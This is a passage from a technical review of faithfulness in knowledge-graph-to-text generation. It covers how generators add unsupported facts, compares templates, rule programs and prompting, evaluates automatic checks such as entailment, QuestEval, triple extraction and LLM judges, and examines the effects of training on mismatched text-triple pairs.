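Forbidding corrections is also different from forbidding additions. Faez and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3 to avoid "adding any information not present in the triples", but it still wrote the text about Ladislaus. Their prompt may have weakened this instruction by also asking for a text that "could have been the origin of the given knowledge graph", since a real source would almost certainly contain more than the triples taken from it.

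Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, provide the best evidence on why generators change false triples. They prompted Llama 3.3 to verbalise true triples, the same triples with entity names switched to make them false, and triples about fictional entities. Llama 3.3 also judged the output, and found unsupported facts in 2.7% of texts from true triples, 1.8% from fictional ones and 20.9% from false ones. Llama therefore departed from the input much more often when the input conflicted with what it had learned than when the entities were new to it.

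The judge may account for part of this increase. It had learned the same facts as the generator, so it could have mislabeled a sentence that was faithful to a false triple as containing an addition. Lango and Dušek ran the same test on a rule-based program, which can't use outside knowledge to correct anything. Its rate rose from 3.4% on true triples to 6.9% on false ones. Subtracting that increase from Llama's 18-point rise leaves about 15 points.

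Kochelka and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they gave generators false triples. This may be partly because their prompt told the models to preserve every value exactly, but they also used different models and different false triples.

This behavior does the most harm when the graph is newer than the generator. If a company has replaced its chief executive since the generator's training ended, the new triple conflicts with what the generator learned, and the generator may write the old name. The downstream model would then train on the outdated fact that the developer wanted to replace. The results for fictional entities suggest that triples about a company founded after the generator's training ended would be safer, since the generator has learned nothing about the company that could conflict with them.

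Developers can test for this before generating a whole corpus by collecting a few hundred triples whose values changed after the generator's training ended, verbalising them and searching the output for the old values. A program can do most of the search because both values are known.

### Templates, rules and free prompts

Giving the generator less freedom, or replacing it with a program, can also prevent additions. One of Faez and colleagues' smaller groups shows the difference. Its three triples are about José Eduardo dos Santos, a former president of Angola, and record his citizenship as Angolan, his religion as Catholicism, and his place of death as Barcelona.

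A simple template for each relation would produce "José Eduardo dos Santos was a citizen of Angola. José Eduardo dos Santos's religion was Catholicism. José Eduardo dos Santos died in Barcelona." DeepSeek-V3 wrote that dos Santos, "a citizen of Angola, was a devout Catholic" and that he "passed away in Barcelona". Its version reads better, but "devout" is unsupported because the triple gives only his religion.

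Templates can be wrong too. One that puts the subject and object in the wrong order will reverse every triple with that relation, and "was a citizen of" is misleading for someone who is still alive. Checking a few sentences for each relation will reveal most of these mistakes.

The main drawback of templates is the work of writing them, and a language model can do that. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) showed WebNLG examples to Llama 3 and had it write short Python snippets that turned the triples into the matching sentences. They kept a snippet if its output was within five edits of the human-written sentence, which produced 3,408 rules. They then had Llama make up examples for other combinations of relations and got about 110,000 more rules from those. If no rule fits a relation, the program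 joins the subject, relation and object.

Lango and Dušek later dropped the example sentences. In their system, language models plan and write a program, then create test inputs for it. Llama 3.3 checks whether each output matches its triples, and the models revise the program when one doesn't. For WebNLG, this produced 16 programs, one for each subject area.

Both teams had specialists look for errors in a sample of WebNLG outputs. A major invention is a fact that the triples don't support, and a minor one is something like a misspelled name. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each problem.

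| Sample and method | Major inventions | Minor inventions | Omissions | Awkward or ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warczyński and colleagues, 75 inputs: | | | | |
| Rules written by Llama 3 | 13 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 7 | 8 | 7 | 19 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 33 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Lango and Dušek, 100 inputs: | | | | |
| Program written by GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 5 | 7 | 6 | 22 |
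| BART, fine-tuned | 40 | 22 | 25 | 20 |

In the earlier study, the rules produced more major inventions than prompting did, though only about ten outputs against five. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some of the sentences Llama generated for the extra rules contained unsupported facts. A rule written to reproduce such a sentence may add the unsupported fact to its output for every input it handles. The developers could have left out the extra rules, which barely improved the scores on the test set.

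The later program had no inventions in 100 outputs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. When Llama 3.3 judged the whole test set, it flagged 2.9% of the program's outputs and 4.4% of the prompted model's. The program's advantage is modest on ordinary triples but much larger on false triples, where the rates were 6.9% and 20.9%.

The program also verbalised the test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card. Its errors are easier to fix because they come from particular lines of code. Two programmers repaired the omissions the reviewers had found, almost always within five minutes each. However, unfamiliar date formats caused some programs to fail, and the judge rated only 73% of the GPT-4.1 program's texts from the separate set of true triples as grammatical, compared with 98% of Llama's.

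Neither study measured variety, but a program with fixed rules will normally word the same input the same way every time. This is a disadvantage for knowledge injection. However, the benefit of extra paraphrases began to level off at around three in the *Knowledge-Instruct* experiment, so a few versions of each rule may be enough. Three versions for each of the roughly 1,500 relations in KELM would make about 4,500 patterns, which people could realistically check. But rules can't easily produce the blog posts and forum replies that some projects want.

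Developers who need that variety can guide a free prompt with a plan. Lango and Dušek's programs typically group triples by subject before turning each group into a sentence, and a generator can work in the same stages. It first assigns each triple to a sentence, then writes each sentence from its own triples alone, and finally joins the sentences. This should prevent mix-ups like the one between Mary and Joseph, because Mary's language would not be in the input for Joseph's sentence. The generator could still add details like "devout", which it added to a single triple, and it could add more when it joins the sentences.

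A project can also use different methods for different facts. Templates are the safest choice for facts that changed after the generator's training ended, because a template can't reintroduce the old value. Free prompting is less risky for facts the generator already has right.

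## Checking the generated text against its triples

Even with a careful prompt, the generated text contains some additions, and nobody can read millions of sentences to find them, so developers rely on automatic checks. Priyanka and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Huidrom and colleagues, who tested 29 metrics on WebNLG against people's ratings of semantic consistency. These metrics don't need a human-written reference sentence.

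The sentence about Neff Maiava is a good trial case. A perfect check would pass its two dates and flag "Albanian" and "actor".

### Comparing names

The simplest check looks for names in the text that are missing from the triples. Rogulsky and colleagues built one with spaCy, a program that finds dates, names of people and places, and similar items. A name can take different forms in the text and the triples, such as "A. Bean" and "Alan Bean", so a separate model scores how similar each name in the text is to those in the triples. If a name isn't similar enough to any of them, the check flags the text.

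In the Maiava sentence, spaCy should find his name, the two dates and "Albanian". Only "Albanian" has no counterpart in the triples, so the check should flag it. But the check would miss "actor" because it is an ordinary noun, so a sentence that called Maiava only "an actor" would pass. The sentence that made the emperor Decius the child of his own son would also pass, because both names are in the triple.

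Rogulsky and colleagues tested the check on 3,000 groups of triples from WebNLG, each with one faithful text and one flawed text. They tried 19 similarity thresholds, and the best gave an F1 score of 83.8. At that threshold, 82% of the faithful texts passed, and 85% of the texts that passed were faithful. Since half the texts were flawed, the check must have caught about 86% of the flawed ones. These figures are probably slightly high, because the threshold was chosen for its score on these same texts.

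### Testing whether one text follows from another

An entailment check uses a classifier that reads two texts, the premise and the hypothesis. It gives three probabilities: that the hypothesis follows from the premise, that it contradicts the premise, and that it does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, run this check in both directions:

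1. A program turns each triple into a simple sentence with a template. If a relation has no template of its own, the program writes "The [relation] of [subject] is [object]".
2. To find omissions, the classifier takes the generated text as the premise and each triple's sentence in turn as the hypothesis. If a sentence doesn't follow from the text, the text has left out that triple.
3. To find additions, the classifier takes all the triples' sentences together as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. If the text doesn't follow, it contains something the triples don't support.

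For Maiava, both dates follow from the generated text, so step 2 should find no omissions. Step 3 should flag the text because the dates don't imply that he was Albanian or an actor. The classifier labels the whole text and doesn't identify which words are unsupported. This hardly matters for one sentence, but in a long article the developer would still have to find the addition. Checking the article sentence by sentence would narrow the search, though in sentences that begin with "he" or "it", the pronoun would first have to be replaced with a name.

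The classifier's probabilities also don't reliably indicate the type of error. Dušek and Kasner give an example in which two triples describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." Neither triple mentions children, so the remark about kids is an unsupported elaboration, but the classifier gave contradiction a probability of 0.72 and neutral only 0.17. A developer who wants to treat contradictions and elaborations differently can't rely on these labels.

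Dušek and Kasner used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, trained on general examples of entailment. On WebNLG, it agreed with crowd workers' ratings on just over 75% of outputs. When the researchers went through 100 of the disagreements, they sided with the classifier in 42. Some of the classifier's errors came from poor templates for turning triples into sentences. The nationality template, "[subject] was [object]", works with "French" but not with "United States".

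The check did better on E2E, a benchmark of restaurant descriptions, where it agreed with a hand-written checking program on 93% of outputs. Dušek and Kasner also compared it with experts' labels. It matched them on 98% of one generator's outputs but only 70% of human-written descriptions, which are more varied. Free wording can cause false alarms, as when a text says "adult-only" for a place marked in its triple as not family-friendly. Teams doing knowledge injection want varied text, so they should expect more false alarms than the benchmark results suggest. Discarding every flagged text would also remove some of that variety.

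Rogulsky and colleagues used only the test for additions. They joined the triples with "and" instead of writing templates. They then tried two classifiers on 8,000 texts, half of them flawed. A version of DeBERTa scored an F1 of 92.2, and RoBERTa scored 90.8. The DeBERTa model accepted 94% of the faithful texts and flagged about 90% of the flawed ones.

Rogulsky and colleagues compare these results with a score of 78.4 for Dušek and Kasner's method, but the scores measure different things. Rogulsky and colleagues scored how well the classifier identified faithful texts, while Dušek and Kasner scored how well their method identified faulty ones. Dušek and Kasner also counted omissions as well as additions as faults, and used the crowd workers' ratings as the correct answers.

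The flawed texts in Rogulsky and colleagues' test each contained between one and six complete triples that were missing from the input. An added triple, such as the population of New York in a sentence about where Ted lives, usually adds a whole clause and a new name or number. Comparing names can detect the new name, and the classifier has a whole unsupported clause to detect. If a text has six such additions, detecting any one of them is enough to flag it.

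Smaller additions are much harder to detect. In "a devout Catholic", "devout" is the only unsupported word in an otherwise correct sentence. When GenVer's generator turned MC Hammer's Grammy nomination into a win, it mainly changed the verb. A score of 92.2 on complete added triples doesn't show how often the classifier would catch changes like these.

### Generating and answering questions

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) checks a text by asking questions about it. One model writes questions from the generated text, and another tries to answer them using only the triples. The models then do the reverse, with questions from the triples and answers from the text. Each answer's score depends on how close it is in meaning to the expected one, so "French" can match "France". If the model finds no answer, the score is 0.

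The models need to be trained on triples, but most question-and-answer datasets are based on ordinary text. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore ran a text-based question generator on human-written descriptions from datasets such as WebNLG. They paired the resulting questions and answers with the triples for each description, which produced training examples without manual labeling.

One example has two triples about the astronomer James Craig Watson, who discovered the asteroid 101 Helena and died of peritonitis. A poor generator garbled his name and wrote that he died in California. The checking system produced the question "Where did james patson die?", found no answer in the triples and gave a score of 0.

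The Maiava text should produce four questions, about his birth date, death date, nationality and occupation. Only the two about dates can be answered from the triples. The triples produce two more questions, both of which can be answered correctly from the text. If the models make no mistakes, four of the six answers are right and the average is 0.67.

The average also depends on how many correct facts accompany the invented ones. If the text had expressed ten triples correctly and added the same two inventions, 20 of 22 answers would be right, for an average of 0.91. Long texts can therefore score well despite containing fabricated facts. A developer can avoid this by reading the unanswerable questions, which also show where the problem is. But the check will still miss the invented occupation if the system generates no question about Maiava's occupation.

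On WebNLG, Data-QuestEval's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.51 for BLEU, a common metric that counts the word sequences a text shares with human-written references. On WikiBio, which pairs Wikipedia biographies with the fact boxes from the same articles, Data-QuestEval's correlation was only 0.18, though no other metric in the comparison did better. The WikiBio ratings cover just 200 examples from three generators. Still, the low correlation is a serious weakness, because KELM's generator made up occupations in biographies.

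Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis*, used Data-QuestEval to filter WikiOFGraph, a dataset of sentences paired with triples. They took the first sentence of nearly every English Wikipedia article, about 6 million sentences, and used Llama 3 to generate triples for each. They then discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, less than 2% of the total.

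We shouldn't expect the same low share in a corpus generated from triples. People wrote WikiOFGraph's sentences and Llama then extracted the triples from them, so no generator could have added facts to the text. If a sentence contains a fact missing from its triples, Llama failed to extract it, and the fact is probably true.

The threshold of 0.3 is also very lenient. Kim and colleagues' examples of discarded pairs include "The Piano Sonata No.", which a program had cut off at the full stop, and "This was the qualification round for MNL-2", where it's unclear what "this" is. These scored 0.11 and 0.13. The Maiava sentence, with its ideal score of 0.67, would pass easily. A developer who uses the same threshold will remove broken sentences but keep most fluent sentences that contain invented facts.

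To test the filter, Kim and colleagues trained T5-large to write text from triples, using 50,000 pairs each time. The model's BLEU score was 45.0 when it was trained only on pairs that had passed the filter and 43.2 when it was trained only on discarded pairs. The filter evidently separated better pairs from worse ones, but the gap is small for such an extreme comparison. BLEU measures similarity to human-written text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter reduced the number of facts the model made up.

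### Extracting triples from the text

To find exactly what the generator added, a developer can extract the triples that the text expresses and subtract the input triples. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) fine-tuned language models to do this in one step. Given the input triples and the text, the model labels each input triple as correct, incorrect or omitted, then outputs a triple for each fact in the text that the input lacks. A triple is incorrect if one of its three parts is wrong in the text or its subject and object are swapped. If two or more parts are wrong, it counts as omitted.

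Two scores summarise the labels:

- Precision = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + extra)
- Recall = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + omitted)

For Maiava, the model should label both dates correct and write two extra triples, (Maiava, nationality, Albanian) and (Maiava, occupation, actor). Precision is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, and recall is 2 ÷ 2, or 1. The list of extra triples is more useful than either score, because a developer can delete just those claims or look them up.

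Efimov-Zhang and colleagues made their training examples by altering faithful pairs from WebNLG and E2E. For instance, if they removed a triple from the input but kept the text, the text then contained an extra fact. They tested the models on altered WebNLG pairs held out from training, and tested GPT-5.1 on the same pairs with instructions and examples but no fine-tuning. The table gives F1 scores for each type of error.

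| Checker | Extra, exact wording | Extra, similar meaning | Omitted, exact wording | Incorrect, exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 82.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 79.2 | 92.9 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 18.0 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 78.1 |

GPT-5.1's score of 18.0 understates its ability to find additions, because exact scoring accepts an extra triple only if it uses the same words as the answer key. Writing "serves" where the key has "city served" counts as an error. The scores for similar meaning are fairer, though somewhat generous because they give partial credit for near misses. Extra facts are also harder to report than omitted or incorrect triples, because a model can copy those triples from its input but has to find an extra fact in the text and put it into words.

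The errors here were complete triples, as in Rogulsky and colleagues' test. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues built a test from errors that nobody had planted by having several models list the errors in 60 KELM texts and then reviewing the lists themselves. Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of 69 on this test, and GPT-5.1 scored 68. Qwen3-8B had averaged 91 across the three types of error in the altered WebNLG pairs. The scoring differed somewhat between the tests, but the size of the drop suggests that artificial errors are easier to detect.

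Qwen3-8B found 87.5% of the additions that the researchers recognised in the KELM texts, and 58% of the additions it reported were correct. So a model of this kind can find most inventions like "Albanian actor", but it also raises many false alarms. However, the researchers worked from the models' lists, so they may have missed additions that no model reported. They also chose the texts for variety rather than at random, so the results can't be used to estimate KELM's error rate. Some of the texts have six triples, although KELM's published procedure allowed at most five, so the sample may include some of the loosely matched Wikipedia pairs that people confuse with KELM.

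Qwen3-8B's mistakes involve small differences like those that artificial tests leave out. It found no error in "He was also nominated for the Heinrich Heine Prize", although according to the triple the writer Max Frisch had received the prize. It also flagged a correct sentence placing Rosewood in the Division of Farrer, New South Wales, apparently because the wording was looser than the relation's name, "located in the administrative territorial entity".

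People also have trouble identifying additions. Crowd workers labeled E2E outputs as correct, as missing something or as having something added. Their agreement was 0.37 for missing content but only 0.10 for added content, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested checks against these labels, none had an F1 above 32 for additions. Because the labels are so inconsistent, we can't tell how much of this poor performance was due to the checks. Anyone labeling a test set should first define what counts as an addition in writing, including borderline cases such as "plays for" when the relation is "club".

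A developer can give the list of errors to a language model and ask for a revision instead of discarding the flagged text. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tried this on WebNLG texts from a strong generator. After three rounds of revision by Llama 3.1 8B, the BLEU score had barely changed, from 53.8 to 53.9. When Llama had to find the errors itself, the score fell to 47.3. A specific list evidently prevents much needless rewriting, but the researchers didn't count how many additions remained.

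### Putting yes-or-no questions to an LLM judge

A developer can also ask a language model whether the text is faithful. Priyanka and colleagues avoid asking for an overall rating. They give the judge the triples and the text with three separate questions:

1. Does the graph support every fact in the text?
2. Are all names and values correct?
3. Are all relations correct, with none reversed or contradicted?

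Each question comes with an example of a violation. To find omissions, the judge also checks whether the text expresses each triple. For Maiava, it should answer no to question 1 and yes to the rest.

Priyanka and colleagues used this method to compare six generators. They fine-tuned two, T5-large and the newer T5-Gemma2, and prompted the other four (GPT-5 mini, Gemma-4-31B, Granite-4.2-30B and Nemotron-3-Ultra) with three worked examples for each input. They tested the generators on the 2017 and 2020 editions of WebNLG and on DART, which adds triples taken from tables. These benchmarks aren't fully independent, since DART includes the 2017 WebNLG data and the 2020 edition extends that data.

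DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash judged the outputs with their reasoning modes off. The table shows the percentage of outputs they flagged on the 2017 edition, which has 1,862 inputs. An output counts as a faithfulness failure if the judge answers "no" to any of the three questions. The last three columns use DeepSeek's answers.

| Generator | Failures, DeepSeek | Failures, GLM | Failures, one triple | Failures, five triples | Omissions, five triples |
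|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 17.5 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 30.9 | 34.3 |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 23.2 | 16.4 | 4.6 | 40.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 9.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Both judges flagged the prompted models' outputs much less often than the fine-tuned models', and scores on the other two benchmarks follow the same pattern. The fine-tuned models also had more outputs that failed on every question. DeepSeek answered no to all three for 146 of T5-large's outputs and 198 of T5-Gemma2's, compared with 20 to 46 for the prompted models.

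DeepSeek flagged unsupported facts in 12.5% of T5-large's outputs and 15.4% of T5-Gemma2's, compared with 3.0% to 6.3% for the prompted models. GLM flagged fewer, at 7.8% and 11.2% for the two fine-tuned models and 1.5% to 4.2% for the prompted ones.

The ranking by BLEU was different. T5-large scored highest on the 2017 edition, at 58.6, while the prompted models scored between 51.9 and 55.5. Fine-tuning on WebNLG teaches a model to write like WebNLG's human authors, which raises its BLEU score. A developer who chose a generator by BLEU would therefore have picked one of the two models the judges rated least faithful.

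The columns for one and five triples help decide how many triples to give a generator at once. DeepSeek flagged 2.6% of Nemotron's one-triple texts and 12.5% of its five-triple texts, about the same rate per triple. For the other prompted models, the rate per triple was lower with five than with one. T5-large and T5-Gemma2 failed more often per triple with five, and left out at least one triple in over a third of their five-triple texts. So giving a current prompted model several triples at once seems to do little harm to accuracy. But a filter that discards a five-triple text for one error also discards the facts from the other four triples.

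All of this assumes the judges' flags are right. To test this, the researchers compared the flags with their hand check of T5-large and Nemotron outputs on 110 of the 2017 inputs. One annotator read the outputs, and a second researcher reviewed each fault the annotator found and each flag the annotator disagreed with.

| Generator and type of fault | Faulty outputs found by hand | DeepSeek: flagged, of which right | GLM: flagged, of which right |
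|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, faithfulness | 14 | 21, 11 | 14, 11 |
| Nemotron, faithfulness | 9 | 6, 1 | 2, 0 |
| T5-large, omissions | 11 | 16, 10 | 13, 9 |
| Nemotron, omissions | 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

Ten outputs, all from T5-large, contained contradictions or altered names. DeepSeek caught all ten and GLM caught eight. The judges also found nearly all the omissions and usually identified the right triple.

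The judges caught only one of the 12 unsupported elaborations the researchers found, three from T5-large and nine from Nemotron. (The counts by error type add up to 13 faulty outputs for T5-large, one fewer than the table gives.) Elaborations were Nemotron's only faithfulness failures, so the judges missed nearly all of that model's failures.

This makes the judges' low failure rates for prompted models hard to interpret. DeepSeek flagged 8.5% of all Nemotron's outputs, close to the 8.2% (9 of 110) that the researchers found faulty in a sample. But in that sample, DeepSeek caught only one of the nine faulty outputs and flagged five good ones. Anyone validating a judge should therefore compare its verdicts with human ones text by text.

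Adding a second judge didn't help, because GLM found none of the nine faults that Nemotron reported. The judges also agreed less about the prompted models than about the fine-tuned ones. Priyanka and colleagues conclude that the judges agree on real errors but raise different false alarms.

The sample is small, so a count of 9 in 110 is consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and a judge that catches over a third of elaborations could still catch only one in 12 by chance. A single annotator did the first reading, and the second researcher could see the judges' explanations, which may have influenced the decisions. If the annotator and both judges missed an error, it isn't in the counts, so the judges' true detection rates may be even lower.

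The prompt's wording probably doesn't explain the misses. Question 1 is directly about unsupported facts, and its example is a text that adds that a novel was published in English. The judges did catch some elaborations in the full set of outputs, mainly where a generator had replaced a relation with a stronger one, such as "language" with "official language". Turning on the judges' reasoning modes might help, but Priyanka and colleagues didn't try it.

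The results on planted errors were much better. GPT-5.1 recovered about 85% of the extra triples in the altered WebNLG pairs when scored by similar meaning. The model, the prompt and the scoring were all different, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the size of the additions. A developer can measure this by adding small elaborations by hand, such as "devout" or a more specific verb, to a few hundred faithful texts. The share a judge catches will be a better guide than its score on complete triples.

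### Looking up the additions

These checks aren't designed to tell whether an addition is true. Suppose a generator receives Maiava's two dates and correctly adds that he was an American Samoan professional wrestler. The text still contains two triples from the input and two extra ones, so its precision is 0.5, the same as with "Albanian actor". The input triples contain nothing about his nationality or occupation, so a check that uses only those triples has to treat the two sentences alike.

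An LLM judge can break this rule because it learned facts about the world in its own training. It may pass an addition that it would have made too. Some of the 11 elaborations that the judges missed could be true facts that the judges had learned, but Priyanka and colleagues compared the texts only with the graphs. When a triple is false, a judge that has learned the real fact may flag a sentence that states the triple faithfully, as Lango and Dušek's judge probably did with the output of their rule-based program.

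Separating true additions from false ones requires a second check against outside sources. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues mention two existing systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024). Both split a text into single facts, which FActScore compares with a knowledge source and SAFE checks using a search engine. Both were built for long texts in general, so neither starts from a set of input triples.

A developer who has the triples can first extract the facts that the text adds to them, then look up only those. For Maiava, that means two searches. Wikipedia's description of him counts against "Albanian" and doesn't support "actor". That lack of support doesn't prove he never acted, so the developer also needs a rule for claims that the sources neither confirm nor rule out. Deleting them is the cautious choice for knowledge injection. Some additions, such as "devout", will rarely have a source.

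The second check is worth doing mainly for knowledge injection. When the training data consists of matched pairs of triples and text, even true additions do harm, so the developer can remove every extra fact without looking it up.

Looking up only the extra facts depends on the first check finding them. If that check works no better than the judges did on Nemotron's text, nearly all the elaborations will go into the corpus without anyone looking them up. The alternative is to look up every statement, which takes many more searches, though one search can cover a claim that several documents repeat.

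Checking every statement can also expose errors in the graph. A news archive from July 2018 would have shown that Stan Lee was still alive, but a website that copies its dates from Wikidata would have repeated the mistake. Older sources can also contradict a correct triple when the fact is new, for example when a company has just replaced its chief executive. The developer should therefore compare the dates of the source and the triple before deciding which to trust.

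## Training models on text and triples that do not match

As the example of Ted and New York showed, training on mismatched pairs leads extractors to leave facts out and generators to add them, even when the additions are true. Experiments with both kinds of model show how strong these tendencies can become and how much they weaken when the pairs are cleaner.

### Extractors that leave facts out

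Rogulsky and colleagues, whose detectors were covered in the last section, also trained extractors on mismatched pairs of text and triples. They call an added fact relevant if the extractor is supposed to output its relation, and irrelevant otherwise. For an extractor of birth dates, an unlabeled birth date is relevant and an unlabeled occupation is irrelevant.

For single sentences and short texts, they started from WebNLG and trained an extractor called PFN on the original pairs and on three altered versions:

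- In the first, they deleted one random triple from every pair that had at least two and left the text alone. This removed 28% of the labels.
- In the second, they kept all the labels but added the text of an unrelated pair to each text, without its triples. This tests whether the first version did harm only because it had fewer labels to learn from.
- In the third, they had Llama 2 add information to each text, mostly of kinds the extractor ignores. They tried five prompts and averaged the results.

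For whole documents, they trained another extractor, DREEAM, on two editions of the same 3,053 articles. The older edition, DocRED, is known for missing labels and averages 12.5 triples per article. The revised edition, Re-DocRED, averages 28.1.

The table shows how the extractors did on test sets with complete labels. Recall is the percentage of the correct triples that the extractor found, and precision is the percentage of its output that was correct.

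| Training pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, original | 93.07 | 92.97 |
| WebNLG, one triple deleted | 91.41 | 73.87 |
| WebNLG, unlabeled text added | 93.12 | 72.95 |
| WebNLG, irrelevant additions by Llama 2 | 92.55 | 90.99 |
| Re-DocRED | 89.87 | 68.79 |
| DocRED | 94.86 | 29.59 |

Extractors trained on incomplete labels missed many more facts, but the facts they extracted were about as accurate as before. Irrelevant additions to the text lowered recall by only two points. Rogulsky and colleagues suggest that recall may have fallen because Llama 2 accidentally added a few relevant facts, or because longer texts are harder to extract facts from.

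Testing a model on incomplete labels can also hide the harm from training on them. When Rogulsky and colleagues tested the DocRED extractor on DocRED's own labels, its recall was 59.79 and its precision 67.51. With complete labels, recall was half as high, and precision was much higher because many of the supposed errors were correct triples missing from the older labels. A developer who tests on a held-out part of a flawed corpus will have the same problem.

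People wrote the texts in the rows with the large drops, and the mismatches came from deleted labels, missing labels or unrelated text, not from facts a model had invented. An extractor can't tell a deleted label from an added fact, so training on invented text should affect it in the same way. But we can't estimate the size of that effect from these drops. The deletions affected every pair with two or more triples, and each one removed a complete fact of a kind the extractor was supposed to find. A current generator adds something to far fewer texts, and many of its additions, such as "devout", don't correspond to any relation in the graph.

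The share of unlabeled facts doesn't reliably predict the loss in recall either. Adding an unrelated text leaves roughly half the facts in each pair unlabeled, but it reduced recall by about as much as deleting 28% of the labels. None of these experiments isolated the case that matters most for generated text, which is a relevant but invented fact, such as a birthplace that isn't in the triples.

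### Extractors trained on generated text

Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*. They wanted to replace REBEL, a large dataset that pairs Wikipedia text with Wikidata triples by automatic matching. Their program sampled sets of connected triples from Wikidata, favoring rare relations, and a language model wrote a text for each set. They made 1.8 million training pairs with OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and a smaller test set with text-davinci-003, both GPT-3.5 models.

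Both models wrote new texts for 50 sets of triples from REBEL, and the facts in each text were listed by hand to compare the quality of the pairs.

| Text | Facts in the text that the triples include | Triples that the text expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (REBEL) | 29% | 56% |
| code-davinci-002 | 57% | 70% |
| text-davinci-003 | 85% | 78% |

Even in the training text, therefore, about 43% of the facts were missing from the triples. This is a serious mismatch, but much smaller than in REBEL, where 71% were missing.

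Josifoski and colleagues then trained extractors on each kind of text and tested them on the text-davinci-003 pairs and on 360 REBEL texts they had relabeled by hand. The table gives F1 scores. The overall score counts every triple equally, while the average by relation gives rare relations as much weight as common ones.

| Extractor and training text | Wikipedia, overall | Wikipedia, by relation | Generated text, overall | Generated text, by relation |
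|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, REBEL | 62.2 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 13.9 |
| T5-base, generated | 48.1 | 33.1 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| T5-large, generated | 61.3 | 51.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 |

The extractor trained on generated text beat the one trained on REBEL by 57 points overall when tested on generated text. On real Wikipedia text, it lost by 14 points overall to the REBEL extractor of the same size, and the two tied when scores were averaged by relation. Training on generated text therefore gave better results only on tests that resembled the training data. The researchers point out that the Wikipedia test favors REBEL's extractor because a few common relations dominate both the test and REBEL.

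Josifoski and colleagues also offer an explanation that is the reverse of Rogulsky and colleagues' finding. An extractor that has learned to find a triple for everything in a text will try to find one for "He plays the guitar", even when Wikidata has no entry for the person. The precision scores on Wikipedia fit this explanation. The extractor trained on generated text scored 53%, and the one trained on REBEL scored 76%. Josifoski and colleagues suggest adding training examples with facts the extractor should ignore.

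Better matching between text and triples can't explain all the gains from training on generated text, because the generated set also has many more examples of a typical relation. The median relation appears 34 times in REBEL and 1,380 times in the generated set, and REBEL's extractor scored close to zero on relations with fewer than 32 examples. A fairer test of matching would train two models on the same triples, one with faithful texts and the other with unfaithful texts.

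More recent projects still have to deal with mismatches. Faez and colleagues also generate text from Wikidata to train extractors. Their task definition requires the text to support every triple but allows it to include facts that the triples don't cover. *HeRE* (2026) instead pairs any Hebrew Wikipedia passage that mentions two entities with every Wikidata triple that links them, then uses a language model to help filter out the wrong pairings. This removes triples that the passage doesn't express, but it can't supply labels for facts that Wikidata lacks.

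### Generators that add facts

The TEKGEN pairs, whose loosely matched Wikipedia sentences led Google's generator to make up occupations, are still in use. *Factual and Edit-Sensitive Graph-to-Sequence Generation via Graph-Aware Adaptive Noising* (2026) trains generators on them and includes an example whose only triple is (The Lion King, director, Roger Allers). The sentence paired with it also describes the film as an animated musical drama and names a second director, Rob Minkoff.

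Hashem, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text*, trace the problem to the usual training objective. In training, the generator adjusts its weights to minimize

−Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, G)

where G is the input and yᵢ is the i-th word of the reference. When the input doesn't determine the next word, the generator gets the lowest average loss by matching how often each continuation occurs in its training data. Suppose that 80 of 100 sentences about people go on to mention an occupation that isn't in the triples. The generator should then give about 80% probability to mentioning one. If it always picks the likeliest continuation when writing, it will mention an occupation every time.

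Additions that follow a pattern should therefore be easier to learn than additions that vary from one sentence to the next. Hashem and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They scored texts from two datasets with FactCC, a classifier that checks whether a text agrees with its source. One dataset pairs facts about houses in Melbourne with estate agents' advertisements, and the other, GenWiki, pairs DBpedia triples with Wikipedia text. On the house data, an ordinary generator scored 49.5, about the same as the advertisements it had learned from (48.5). On GenWiki, the same kind of generator scored 79.9, well above the Wikipedia text (53.8). The difference may arise because advertisements repeat the same selling points, while the extra facts in Wikipedia sentences are more varied.

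### How much the pairs add

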